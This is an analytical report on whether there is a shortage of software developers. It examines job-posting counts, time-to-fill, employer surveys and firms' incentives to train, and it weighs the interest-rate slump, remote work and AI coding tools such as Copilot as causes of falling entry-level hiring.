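When employers say they are short of software workers, they point to jobs that stay open, the months it takes to fill them, and surveys in which managers say their teams are too small. They seldom cite pay. Evidence about vacancies and hiring is closer to economists' idea of a shortage than data on degrees or salaries, but few of the figures include the wage offered, and fewer measure how hard the employer tried to fill the job.

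### Counting job advertisements

The most quoted measure is Indeed's index of software job advertisements on its American site, with February 2020 set at 100. The first 2025 reading below comes from the St. Louis Fed's copy of the index, FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026), and the May 2026 reading comes from a later month of the same series. The August 2025 reading comes from FRED Trends, a site that copies the Fed's data. The figures for late February 2025 and June 2026 are calculated from percentages published by Indeed Hiring Lab, the company's research arm. The peak figure is approximate.

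| Date | Index |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | 100 |
| Peak, early 2022 | about 230 |
| 7 February 2025 | 66.0 |
| Late February 2025 | about 63 |
| 1 August 2025 | 65.4 |
| 9 May 2026 | 74.0 |
| June 2026 | 72.5 |

According to FRED's notes, Indeed sometimes revises the whole series and adjusts it for the seasons using hiring patterns from 2017 to 2019, so gaps of a point or two mean little, but the large movements are clear. Software advertisements fell by nearly three-quarters from their peak, then rose by almost 15% between late February 2025 and June 2026, mostly because of senior jobs. Advertisements of all kinds fell by 7% over the same 16 months but were still about as numerous as in February 2020. Poleg's *Software development job postings vs. all jobs* shows that software advertisements were still much weaker than advertisements overall in August 2026.

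The index measures only demand. The number of workers has grown since 2020, as colleges have produced record numbers of computing graduates, while employers are posting about a quarter fewer software job advertisements. Whatever the balance was in February 2020, it has probably moved towards a surplus since then, at least for the occupation as a whole.

Other counts from 2026 give more support to employers' complaints. CompTIA (2026) announced that demand for technical staff had reached a three-year high in September. AlbanyCEO's *New Tech Job Postings Hit Three-Year High* (2026) reports from CompTIA's figures that active advertisements for software developers rose by 32.3% between January and April. Indeed's count rose by 14% in the year to April (Fortune, 2026).

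Part of the gap may come from how "active" advertisements are counted. A footnote in CompTIA's *Tech hiring intent unexpectedly increases in October* explains that they include advertisements carried over from earlier months. If employers place 100 new advertisements every month and each stays up for a month, the active count is 200, with 100 new and 100 old. If employers start leaving them up for two months, the count rises to 300, even though employers have added no jobs.

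CompTIA's July figures, reported by CBINEWS, include about 603,000 active technical job advertisements, of which nearly 260,000 were new and some 343,000 were left over. Dividing the leftover advertisements by the new ones gives an average life of about 40 days. The 343,000 are also a rough estimate of the posts open at any one moment, and they equal 3.5 for every 100 people in what CompTIA counts as the technical workforce. The official number of openings in the whole economy was 7.7 million in October, or about 4.7 for every 100 people in work (Inside INdiana Business, *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, most since 2024*, 2026). An advertisement can cover several jobs, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that technical employers have unusually many empty posts. The government's survey sorts openings by industry and not by occupation, so a closer official comparison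 is impossible.

Other counts published in the autumn of 2026 were weaker than CompTIA's. Rachitsky found that openings for engineers at technology companies worldwide grew by only 2.5% in the latest year, after growing by 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, and had slipped below their March level. In the Seattle area, one of the industry's main centers, technology job postings fell by 44% (Clarridge, *Tech job postings plunge 44% in the Seattle area as competition surges*, 2026). In Australia, technology vacancies fell by 15% in a year, or about 5,000 jobs, according to Information Age's *Tech job vacancies plunge 15pc in a year* (2026).

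### What an advertisement misses

A company may list one remote job in ten cities, and recruiters may copy it to other sites. Firms that count job postings try to remove the duplicates, with varying success. The counts also miss the many jobs that companies fill without advertising, through referrals, promotions or buying a smaller firm.

Companies sometimes advertise jobs they are not trying to fill. They do this to collect CVs or to look as if they are growing, or they forget to take old advertisements down. Greenhouse, which sells recruiting software, estimated that its customers were not trying to fill between 18% and 22% of the jobs they advertised in any quarter of 2024.

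Idle advertisements probably can't explain all of the gap between openings and hires. In Rachitsky's figures for engineers, openings have risen and hires have fallen, so hires per opening have dropped by 42% since January 2024. If a fifth of openings were idle at the start, about 54% would have to be idle now to account for the whole fall. That seems too high, even though one count is worldwide and the other American. Employers must also be taking longer to fill real jobs or giving up on more of them.

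An employer can also advertise in a way that keeps applicants away, so a low number of applicants does not necessarily mean that workers are scarce. In 2020 the Justice Department sued Facebook over some 2,600 jobs that the company had set aside for foreign employees it was sponsoring for permanent residence. Facebook left these jobs off its careers site and took applications only by post. For 99.7% of them it received one American applicant or none, while similar jobs on its site typically drew 100 or more. Facebook settled the case in 2021.

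### How long jobs stay open

If job advertisements are hard to count, the time employers take to fill a job might be a better guide to a shortage. In the Linux Foundation survey by Gerosa and colleagues, 56% of organisations said they take more than three months on average to fill a technical post. Employers often cite such delays as proof of a shortage.

The time to fill a job depends on three things:

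T = 1/(a × s × h)

T is the expected time in weeks to fill the job, a is the number of applicants a week, s is the share the employer finds suitable, and h is the share of offers that people accept. With 20 applicants a week, of whom 1% are suitable, and half of all offers accepted, T is 1/(20 × 0.01 × 0.5), or 10 weeks. If the employer raises pay and people accept 80% of offers, T falls to about 6 weeks. If it keeps pay the same but finds 3% of applicants suitable, T falls to just over 3 weeks. A ten-week delay alone therefore doesn't show whether workers are scarce, pay is low or the employer is fussy.

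A firm with no urgent project can also hold out for an ideal candidate, so openings may last a long time in a weak job market as well as a strong one.

JobTarget's *Q3 2025 Technology/Software Report* (2025) shows how easily unfilled jobs can be mistaken for a shortage of workers. JobTarget, which distributes job advertisements, reported that its customers filled 14,637 technology jobs in July 2025 but only 2,389 in September, while the number of new advertisements hardly changed. It blamed a widening skills gap, but the supply of qualified programmers cannot shrink by 84% in two months. A hiring freeze could cause such a fall, and so could a delay in recording hires, since many jobs advertised in September would not yet have been filled when JobTarget counted them.

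How long an advertisement stays online also doesn't show whether anyone got the job. Half of new American advertisements disappear within 28 days, according to MobiusEngine's *What job postings say about work* (2026), but an advertisement disappears whether the employer fills the job or cancels it.

### What employers say in surveys

The Linux Foundation's figure of 47% understaffed in AI and machine learning comes from asking organisations to rate their "current staffing capacity" on a five-point scale. In AI, 17% chose "significantly understaffed" and 30% "somewhat understaffed", while 29% said they were well staffed or overstaffed. In cybersecurity and compliance, 40% said they were understaffed to some degree.

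The question does not cover pay, or whether the organisation had a vacancy or the money for one. In the same survey, 47% named tight budgets as an obstacle to adopting new technology, and 41% named a lack of skilled staff. A manager who wants two more engineers without the budget to hire them would count as understaffed in the survey, but would not add to a shortage as economists define it.

When the survey asked how organisations would meet their AI needs, 46% put training existing staff first, 25% preferred consultants, and only 19% put hiring first. Some may have chosen training because they had already tried to hire and failed. Still, with so few making hiring their priority, the 47% of organisations short of AI staff cannot all be competing for the same few engineers.

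The survey's sample was not random, although its stated margin of error of 4.9 points assumes that it was. The Linux Foundation recruited respondents through its own members, subscribers and social media, as well as a commercial panel. Of the 1,077 people who began the survey, 400 gave usable answers, and only 22% of those worked for organisations based in the United States or Canada. KodeKloud, which sells technical courses, sponsored the report.

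The most useful result may be the trend, since any bias is likely to be similar from year to year. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of organisations understaffed in AI fell from 59% to 47%, and the share understaffed in cybersecurity fell from 54% to 40%. Understaffing fell in all five technical fields in the survey. Employers still commonly report understaffing, but less often than they did a year earlier.

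Official surveys use more exact questions. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, contacts employers some weeks after they advertise and asks whether they filled the job, how many people applied, how many were qualified and how many were suitable. The answers can distinguish jobs that drew no applicants from jobs that drew many applicants whom the employer rejected. Britain's Employer Skills Survey counts a vacancy as a skill shortage only if the employer found it hard to fill because applicants lacked the right skills, qualifications or experience. By that test, 27% of British vacancies in 2024 were skill shortages, down from 36% in 2022. These surveys still rely on each employer's opinion of who is suitable.

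### Two suitable applicants out of 200

Suppose a company advertises for a developer at $130,000. Over ten weeks 200 people apply, the company judges two of them suitable, and one accepts. The manager can truthfully complain that hiring took ten weeks, and the rejected applicants that 200 people applied for one job.

A job with 200 applicants, only two of them suitable, could be part of a shortage. If 100 companies each had one such job and the same 200 people applied to all of them, every company might find the same two people suitable, and 98 jobs would stay empty. If each company found a different pair suitable, there would be 200 suitable people for 100 jobs, which is a surplus. In both cases, each company sees 200 applicants and two good ones. Even the Australian questions would not reveal the difference, because they count the applicants for each job and not how many jobs each person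 applied for.

It could also be a difficult search, in which more than two of the applicants could do the job but the company cannot tell which. Suppose ten of the 200 are capable, and a quick look at CVs lets through 90% of the capable people and 10% of the others. The company then interviews nine capable people and 19 others, so about one interviewee in three could do the job. If 1,000 people apply and the same ten are capable, it interviews nine capable people and 99 others, so only one in twelve could do the job. Hiring is much harder, although the number of capable applicants is the same.

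Something like this is probably happening, because applying has become so easy. In June 2025 the *New York Times* reported that people were sending about 11,000 applications a minute through LinkedIn, 45% more than a year earlier, with AI tools writing many of them. Recent graduates have also been joining Indeed in large numbers, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). In the Linux Foundation survey, 35% of organisations said it was hard to verify the skills that candidates claimed. Applicants see a flood of applications as a glut of workers, while employers who have to sort through them feel there is a shortage, but the number of applications per job doesn't measure either one.

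Or the company may be asking for a lot. If an advertisement lists seven requirements and half the applicants meet each one, independently of the others, then only 200 × (1/2)⁷, or about 1.6 people, meet them all. Dropping two requirements would raise the number to about six. The true numbers would be higher, since people who know one tool often know a related one, but long lists still rule out many applicants.

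A practical way to tell these cases apart is to ask what would fill the job faster. Higher pay helps if suitable people are turning the job down or never applying. A better skills test would help more if the employer has trouble identifying suitable applicants, and a shorter list of requirements would help more if the current list is too demanding.

### What counts as "qualified"

Employers can also change their requirements without any change in the workforce. By April 2026, more than 47% of software job advertisements on Indeed mentioned AI, according to Fortune. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came out in late February 2025, so nobody outside the company could have had much more than a year's experience with it by then. An experienced programmer who was qualified in 2024 may no longer qualify for a job with the same title. Some of the new requirements reflect a real change in the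 work, and others are probably there because other companies have added them.

Requirements also respond to the number of people looking for work. Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance found that after the 2007 to 2009 recession, employers asked for more education and experience in places where unemployment had risen more. If employers ask for more when workers are plentiful, a rise in the share of applicants they call unqualified can be a sign of a surplus.

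Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, made the best-known case against the employers in *Why Good People Can't Get Jobs* (2012). He argues that many companies treat hiring like buying a spare part. They want someone who has already done exactly the same job elsewhere, they won't pay extra, and they leave the job empty when nobody fits. Software that screens applications makes this worse by rejecting anyone who lacks a single listed requirement. One correspondent told Cappelli of a company that rated none of its 25,000 applicants for an ordinary engineering job as qualified. He adds that company accounts record what an employee costs but not what an empty job costs, so an unfilled job can look like a saving.

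The anecdotes can't show how common the behaviour is, but the Linux Foundation survey offers some support. In the survey, 73% of organisations called hands-on experience from earlier jobs very or extremely important in judging a candidate's technical skills, compared with 31% for certificates and 29% for degrees. The report says that employers value certificates above degrees, but the difference is only two percentage points, and slightly more organisations called degrees "extremely important". New graduates can get a certificate or a degree without an employer's help, but not experience from an earlier job.

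Employers have reasonable answers to this. A weak developer can take up colleagues' time and damage a system that customers depend on, so rejecting a good candidate may do less harm than accepting a bad one. In the Linux Foundation survey, 30% of organisations said that hiring the wrong person and having to start again was a problem. Some companies are also spending money on the search. Rachitsky found that job openings for recruiters at technology companies had risen by nearly 300% since mid-2023, although many of those recruiters may be looking for people outside software.

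### Why firms don't train more people themselves

Employers who cannot find workers with the skills they need could train some. Gary Becker's *Human Capital* (1964) gives economists' standard explanation of why they hesitate. Training in skills that are useful to many firms raises what a worker can earn elsewhere, so the firm that pays for it must then either raise the worker's pay to match or lose the worker to a rival.

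In an invented example, a company pays a beginner $80,000 in the first year. The beginner does work worth $60,000 and takes up $20,000 of colleagues' time, so the company loses $40,000. After that, the beginner can do work worth $130,000 a year. If rivals will pay $130,000, the company has to pay the same to keep the worker and never recovers its $40,000. It would break even only if the beginner accepted $40,000 in the first year, which few graduates with rent and loans could manage.

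Firms do train people in practice, and *Why Do Firms Train?* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1998) explains why. Rivals can't easily see how good a worker has become, and changing jobs is inconvenient, so trained workers often earn less than they produce. If the beginner stays for two more years at $110,000, the company gains $20,000 a year and recovers its $40,000. If one trainee in three leaves after the first year, it recovers about $26,700 per trainee on average, a loss of about $13,300. Small changes in how readily people change jobs can therefore determine whether a company trains anyone.

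This makes employers partly responsible for the problem they complain about, though no single company can solve it. All of them would gain from a larger pool of trained developers, but each would prefer the others to pay for the training. Some governments try to spread the cost among employers. Since 2017 Britain has charged large employers 0.5% of their pay bill and let them spend the money on apprenticeships.

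Employers reply that they do train. In the Linux Foundation survey, 57% of organisations said they deal with gaps by training existing technical staff, more than the 49% that hire. Organisations that said training was better than hiring for keeping staff outnumbered those that said the opposite by 7.7 to one, which suggests they don't greatly fear losing the people they train. But these are mostly people the company already knows and who have shown that they will stay. Only 34% said they hire junior people and train them.

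The survey's conclusion that bringing in new staff takes 53% longer than retraining existing staff also depends on including about five months of searching in the new hire's total. Without the search, retraining takes longer. Taking the middle of each answer band, a new hire needs just under four months to reach normal productivity, while an existing employee needs about five and a half months to do so in a new technical role. A company that could find people quickly would therefore have less reason to train its own, and one that has 200 applicants for a job may not need five months to fill it.

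## Fewer jobs for beginners, and why

Only about a third of organisations in the Linux Foundation survey said they hire junior people and train them. Several kinds of data show that American employers have cut back on beginners much more than on experienced developers since 2022, but they point to different causes. The jobs should come back when hiring recovers if a slump is to blame, but many may be gone for good if AI now does the work that firms used to give beginners.

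### How far beginners have fallen behind

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll processor ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups, which include software development, and rose by about 10% in the other three. The number in the exposed groups is about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81).

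Those groups also include customer service staff and many others. For developers alone, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes charts that it updates every month. In October 2026 they showed a large fall in employment at ages 22 to 25, modest falls in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers. The first version of the payroll study, in August 2025, found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. More than a year later, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) still used a figure of 20%, which probably understates the fall by now.

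Job advertisements and staff records show the same split. The advertisement figures below come from the study by the Burning Glass Institute and Girls Who Code that Lichtenberg reports, and the staff figures come from Pave's clients.

| Measure | Beginners | Experienced workers |
|---|---|---|
| Number employed in AI-exposed jobs, November 2022 to June 2026 | down 11% (aged 22–25) | up about 10% (aged 35–49) |
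| Share of software engineering staff, late 2023 to third quarter of 2025 | 22.9% to 16.7% (two most junior grades) | 9.1% to 11.6% (two senior grades) |
| Share of developer advertisements, early 2022 to early 2026 | 19.3% to 14.1% (two years' experience or less) | 10.7% to 15.9% (ten years or more) |

The fall looks steepest at the largest technology companies. At 12 of them, entry-level hiring is about 65% below its 2019 level, while hiring of engineers at all levels is down 11%. These figures come from the investment firm SignalFire and appear in Northeastern University's *Big tech quietly stopped hiring junior coders and the data proves it*. The entry-level figure probably includes beginners outside engineering, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Beginners have also gained little from the recent recovery in software job advertisements. Senior jobs made up 71% of the increase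 between May 2025 and May 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab.

Employers have reduced the number of young workers by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing more. Young workers in the payroll data have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, by at least as much in the occupations where AI can do most. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs has declined steadily. According to Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, it fell by 3% in the year to July 2026, the 34th month in a row in which it was lower than a year earlier. A drop of 11% over 43 months is about the same annual rate.

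The payroll study follows a fixed set of firms, most of them fairly large, so it leaves out start-ups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern in national surveys. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than its direction.

### When the shift began

Shrinidhi Rao, who worked on the Burning Glass study, told Lichtenberg that job advertisements for beginners had also fallen for paralegals, marketing assistants and data scientists, and took this as a sign that AI was the cause. But a general hiring slump would also affect many occupations, and the dates in the study fit a slump better.

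In early 2022, the share of developer advertisements open to beginners was 8.6 points higher than the share asking for ten years' experience. By early 2023 it had fallen below that share, and by early 2026 it was 1.8 points below. More than four-fifths of the 10.4-point swing therefore happened in about a year, and ChatGPT was only a few months old by the end of it. GitHub Copilot, the first AI coding assistant that companies used widely, went on sale to large firms in January 2023. AI can hardly have started the shift, although it may explain why beginners have not recovered.

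Hiring also began to fall before the AI tools arrived. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found that technical hiring at 5,414 large firms started to decline in March 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. Higher rates make it more expensive to fund projects that take years to pay off. The firms had also hired unusually fast in 2021, so some of them probably had more developers than they needed. At firms that never bought Copilot, monthly hiring fell by a third, from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024.

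A change in tax law also put pressure on hiring. From 2022, American companies had to deduct the cost of developing software, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once. A start-up with $1 million of sales and $1 million of developers' salaries made no profit, but it could deduct only a tenth of the salaries in the first year, so it owed 21% tax on $900,000, which is $189,000. Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States in July 2025.

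### Why a slump hurts beginners most

High interest rates and taxes make developers at every level more expensive, but beginners suffer most because they depend entirely on new hiring. The Economic Policy Institute attributes young graduates' troubles to the low hires rate, which is the number of people hired in a month as a share of all employed. For the whole economy, the rate was about 3.3% in 2025, down from 3.9% in 2019.

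Suppose a company has 1,000 developers. In a normal year 120 leave and the company adds 30 posts, so it hires 150 people. In a slump only 80 leave, because other firms aren't hiring either, and the company adds no posts, so it hires 80 people. That is 47% fewer, without any layoffs. The developers who already work there may hardly notice, but graduates have far fewer openings to apply for and sometimes compete for them against experienced people who have lost jobs elsewhere.

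This explains why young workers of all kinds have struggled, but not as easily why those in AI-exposed jobs have done so much worse than others their age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. The gap stayed at 18 points when they adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) concludes that interest rates are a poor explanation for the outsized fall in entry-level hiring. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked.

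Other evidence supports the slump as an explanation. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, note that young workers in exposed occupations fell behind in much the same way around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI existed. They also cite a 2026 study by Tucker, of the Census Bureau, which found a 12.4% relative decline among workers aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

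The payroll gap also shrinks from 18 points to 9 when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, and is then barely distinguishable from zero. Part of the gap may therefore come from weak hiring in graduate jobs generally. But graduate jobs are also the ones where AI can do the most work, so this adjustment may remove some of AI's effect as well.

### Remote work

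Economists at the New York Fed instead attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work. Beginners learn by asking colleagues questions and having them check their work. This is harder when the colleagues are at home, so firms with remote staff have a reason to prefer people who need little help.

There is good evidence for this mechanism in software. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied engineers at a large American company whose main site had two buildings several blocks apart. Before the pandemic, engineers in the same building as their whole team received 22% more comments on their code than engineers with a teammate in the other building. The advantage largely disappeared when the offices closed. Sitting together also made engineers, especially senior ones, write less code, so training beginners reduces a team's output, and remote teams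 can avoid that loss by not training them.

The 64% covers graduates of all subjects, and the share for computing could be higher or lower. Software is among the easiest jobs to do from home, which suggests it is higher. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026 was higher in occupations where more work can be done remotely. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work, the gap they found between the most and least AI-exposed occupations fell only from 18 points to 15. Remote work may therefore explain much of young graduates' unemployment but little of the difference between AI-exposed jobs and others.

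### A natural experiment with Copilot

In all these comparisons between occupations, it's hard to tell what caused a change, because software development is highly exposed to AI, went through a hiring boom in 2021 and is easy to do remotely. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can also mislead, because the firms that bought Copilot were already growing faster. When Raymond and Dillon made this simple comparison around the release of ChatGPT, the eventual buyers' technical hiring fell by 10.1% relative to other firms, but their technical workforce grew by 6.7%. The same comparison could therefore be used to argue that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them.

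Raymond and Dillon needed a reason for some firms to buy Copilot earlier than others that had nothing to do with their hiring plans. They used the timing of each firm's regular contract meetings with GitHub, a Microsoft service where developers store code and review each other's changes. The meetings followed a schedule set before Copilot existed. Together, the firms employed 38% of American programmers.

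At a large company, lawyers, security staff and purchasing staff must approve a new AI tool before developers can install it, and getting them together takes time. A contract review already brings them together, so a firm with a review in March 2023 could buy Copilot more easily than a similar firm with a review in November, purely because of the date.

The review dates affected purchases of Copilot. Before their reviews, about 4% of firms without Copilot bought it each month, and this rate jumped in the month of the review. A year after their reviews, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms that had not yet had their reviews.

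Hiring then fell. Twelve months after the review, firms were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month than firms that had not had a review. This average includes many firms whose decisions the review did not change. If the review affected hiring only by getting some firms to buy Copilot, the whole fall must have come from those firms, about a fifth of the total. To estimate the effect on them, Raymond and Dillon divided the change in hiring by the change in Copilot purchases:

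effect of Copilot = change in hiring after review / change in share of firms with Copilot

Both changes come from the same comparison of reviewed and unreviewed firms. The monthly figures give a fall of 34% (−0.079/0.193 = −0.41 in logarithms). The quarterly figures, which Raymond and Dillon use for their more detailed results, give a fall of 29%, so a firm that hired 55 technical workers a quarter would go from 55 to 39.

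The 7.6% fall is statistically significant, though not by much. The 29% fall is much less precise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%. It is the best single estimate, but the effect could be much smaller.

Raymond and Dillon did not detect an increase in dismissals, and firms' total technical workforce hardly changed in the first year. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6% cut in hiring means 16 fewer hires over a year. That is 2% of the workforce, which is too small a change for the study to measure reliably. Studies that look only at total employment can therefore miss a large change in hiring.

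The firms also had 14% fewer technical job advertisements open, but each stayed up for about as long as before. If the firms had been struggling to find people with new AI skills, the advertisements should have stayed up longer, so it looks as though they wanted fewer people.

Raymond and Dillon also tested other explanations. Contract reviews held before Copilot's launch had no effect on hiring, so the fall was not part of a yearly budget cycle. A general hiring freeze would also have reduced hiring of accountants, which did not fall after the reviews. The results barely changed when they allowed for different trends among large and small firms.

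### Which developers firms stopped hiring

Hiring fell mainly for junior people in jobs that involve a lot of coding. Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read job descriptions people posted on LinkedIn and estimate how much of each job was writing, testing, explaining or debugging code. The share was 47% for software engineers and 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on physical products and chips. Among firms that the review led to buy Copilot, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%. Raymond and Dillon detected no fall in hiring of experienced software engineers, or of systems and infrastructure engineers, who write less code.

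The estimate for experienced software engineers was a drop of about 15%, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so a real fall can't be ruled out. Firms that had reached their reviews also hired about 13% fewer experienced engineers from outside, while the number they moved from other posts inside the firm held steady. The experienced engineers they did hire had about 1.3 more years since their degree and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's or doctorate. Experienced developers may therefore also have found it harder to get a new job.

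In this study, "junior" means interns, trainees and people early in their careers. The junior engineers had finished their degrees 4.8 years earlier on average, so the group includes more than new graduates.

Firms cut back on juniors even though, in experiments, beginners usually gain the most speed from AI. A firm can give the tool to a senior developer instead. Junior developers often get small, well-defined tasks that a senior colleague can describe and check, and with Copilot the senior colleague can do many of these tasks without handing them over. A senior developer's own coding also involves design decisions and responsibility for the result, which are harder to pass to a machine.

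The payroll data fit this account. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations in which users mostly hand tasks over to it from those in which they mostly work alongside it. Employment of young workers fell only in the occupations where users mostly hand tasks over. Employers may also be changing the junior jobs that remain. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) analysed 9.4 million American job advertisements in all occupations for *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*. They found that since late 2023 employers have shifted their advertising away from jobs that AI can help with and rewritten the jobs they still advertise to include less of that work. Both changes contribute to the shift in junior jobs, while the change in which jobs are advertised accounts for about 71% of the shift in senior jobs.

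### How much of the decline comes from AI

At the firms in Raymond and Dillon's study, technical hiring fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, or about 16 fewer hires per firm each quarter. They calculated that Copilot caused 10% of this fall if they counted only the average effect of reaching a review, and 19% if they counted the effect on firms that bought Copilot because of the review. The share rises to 51% if every firm with Copilot cut hiring by as much as those firms did. Even by the highest estimate, about half of the fall had other causes. AI's share was probably larger for beginners in coding jobs, because that is where firms made their cuts.

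The result applies to individual firms, not the whole job market. Some graduates these firms did not hire will have found work at smaller companies or in other technical jobs. But if firms with Copilot took business from competitors, the competitors may have hired less as well. The study also relies largely on LinkedIn profiles, so it shares the weaknesses of other CV data. Eleanor Dillon, one of its two authors, works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, although a finding that Copilot reduces junior hiring is unlikely to help sell it.

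The data also end in June 2025. For most of that period Copilot completed lines of code and answered questions in a chat window. Today's coding agents can carry out a whole task, including testing the code and fixing what fails. They are much stronger substitutes for a junior developer, and perhaps for some experienced ones. They also make software cheaper, which could lead companies to build more of it. Asher Bantock, a SignalFire researcher, argues in IT Brew's *‘AI code apocalypse’ hasn’t hit engineers as hard as the industry may think* that engineers always have a backlog, so when they get faster there is more for them to do. That argument applies better to the engineers a company already has than to applicants with no experience.

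The strongest evidence that AI has had little effect comes from Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including software development, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. In 2025 they reported that AI chatbots had no effect on either, with estimates precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%. Their later work finds a decline among young workers but, as Meng and Chen report, it is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage staff to use AI. It probably would be concentrated there if AI were the main cause.

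The Danish study measures something different from Raymond and Dillon's. Its first results cover the pay and hours of people who already had jobs, which do not change when employers stop hiring beginners. Both studies found that existing staff were largely unaffected. The Danish study is strong evidence against the idea that AI has already pushed many experienced developers out of work, but weaker evidence about graduates who never got a first job.

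Many American studies have also found no clear effect on total employment. Meng and Chen asked how large an effect these studies could have missed. American workers used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their work hours between late 2024 and mid-2026 and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Even if employers had cut jobs to match every hour saved, total employment would have fallen by only about 2%, a drop that is hard to detect among everything else that affects jobs.

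Meng and Chen then reran two of the comparisons with data from the monthly household survey. For every 10% of work time spent using AI, the comparisons could not rule out falls in employment of up to 3.9% and 4.5%. Turning all the saved time into job cuts would produce falls of about 3.6% and 3.5%, respectively. So the studies that found no effect would probably have found none even if employers had cut as many jobs as the time savings allowed. This does not show that employers made such cuts. Meng and Chen also chose some of their settings after seeing the results, and their calculation assumes that AI has the same effect per hour of use in every occupation.

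The possible effect is larger for developers because they use AI more. In an occupation whose workers spend 30% of their time using AI, about a tenth of the jobs could be lost under the same assumptions. If employers made that cut entirely by hiring fewer people, almost all of it would fall on beginners.

The slump probably caused most of the early decline, and AI has probably contributed a growing share since about 2024. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare workers within the same firms, the decline in AI-exposed jobs becomes statistically clear only in 2024, and they think the earlier declines probably had other causes.

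### What each explanation predicts

If high interest rates, the tax change and over-hiring caused the fall in beginners' jobs, those jobs should come back. Interest rates have fallen from their peak, Congress has reversed the tax change, and companies that hired too many people in 2021 have had five years to adjust. Advertisements for software jobs have been rising since early 2025, but mostly for senior people. Firms often rehire experienced staff first, so this could still be the start of an ordinary recovery, though that becomes less likely the longer it goes on without beginners.

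The economist Lisa Kahn found in 2010 that, well over a decade after graduating, people who left American colleges in the recession of the early 1980s still earned less than those who graduated in better years. People who left college in 2023 to 2026 may have a similar disadvantage even if hiring fully recovers, especially if employers then prefer the newest graduates.

If remote work is the main cause, beginners' prospects should improve as firms bring teams back to the office, even without a boom. Firms that work in person should also hire more beginners than remote firms do, so graduates could improve their chances by applying to in-person firms.

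If AI is the main cause, beginners' jobs will stay scarce even when companies resume hiring, and the losses should be greatest in jobs that are mostly coding. They may also spread to older workers as the tools improve. The Stanford lab already sees weak signs of a similar gap among workers up to age 34. In that case, a student might do better in work that combines programming with something else, such as hardware, security or knowledge of a particular industry. The junior jobs that Copilot did not affect were of this kind.

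### Where future senior developers will come from

Cutting junior hiring could also cause a shortage of experienced developers later. Almost every senior developer started as a junior, so firms that stop hiring beginners are not training replacements for the experienced people who leave.

A cut in beginner hiring can take years to reduce the number of senior developers. Suppose an industry employs 100,000 senior developers and 6% of them leave the field each year. It hires 10,000 beginners a year, and 6,000 of these become senior five years later, replacing those who leave. Then firms cut beginner hiring by 40%, to 6,000 a year. The number of seniors stays the same for five years, because beginners hired before the cut are still moving up. After that, only 3,600 people a year become senior, and in another five years the number of seniors falls to about 89,000. If firms still want 100,000,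 they are about 11,000 short.

Hiring fewer beginners appears to save money for the first five years. Firms that do so also have little reason to change, because each can hope to hire senior developers trained elsewhere.

Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, think AI makes this worse by taking away the work through which beginners learn. They interviewed six senior engineers in South Korea and eight students or recent graduates, none of whom had started work as developers. They concluded that small bug fixes and routine features, which companies used to give to newcomers, now go to senior engineers working with AI. They also concluded that students use AI so routinely in their courses that it is hard for any one of them to stop and struggle through a problem alone. Because the study covers 14 people drawn from the authors' own contacts, it can describe how this might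 happen but not how common it is.

The shortage in the example depends on demand for senior developers holding up. It disappears if AI reduces that demand by 11% over the same ten years, and a larger reduction would create a glut of experienced people too. The shortage could also be smaller if AI shortens training by explaining unfamiliar code to beginners, or if firms recruit people from related jobs such as testing and infrastructure. An employer who expects AI agents to do senior work by 2031 has no reason to train beginners for it now, but one who expects to need senior developers in 2036 would have to start hiring beginners by 2031, probably before the shortage shows up in pay or unfilled jobs.

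## Specialists in machine learning

If experienced developers are scarce, the people who build AI systems should be even scarcer. In the summer of 2025, while new computing graduates struggled to find first jobs, Meta offered a few AI researchers pay packages worth $100 million or more. But definitions of "AI worker" range from this small group of researchers to about a sixth of the American workforce.

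### What counts as an AI job

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University warns that counts of AI jobs mix people who build AI systems with people who use AI tools in other work and people whose tasks AI might change. CSET's own first count, *The U.S. AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus and Mutis, 2021), mixed these groups by including everyone in occupations that play some part in developing AI.

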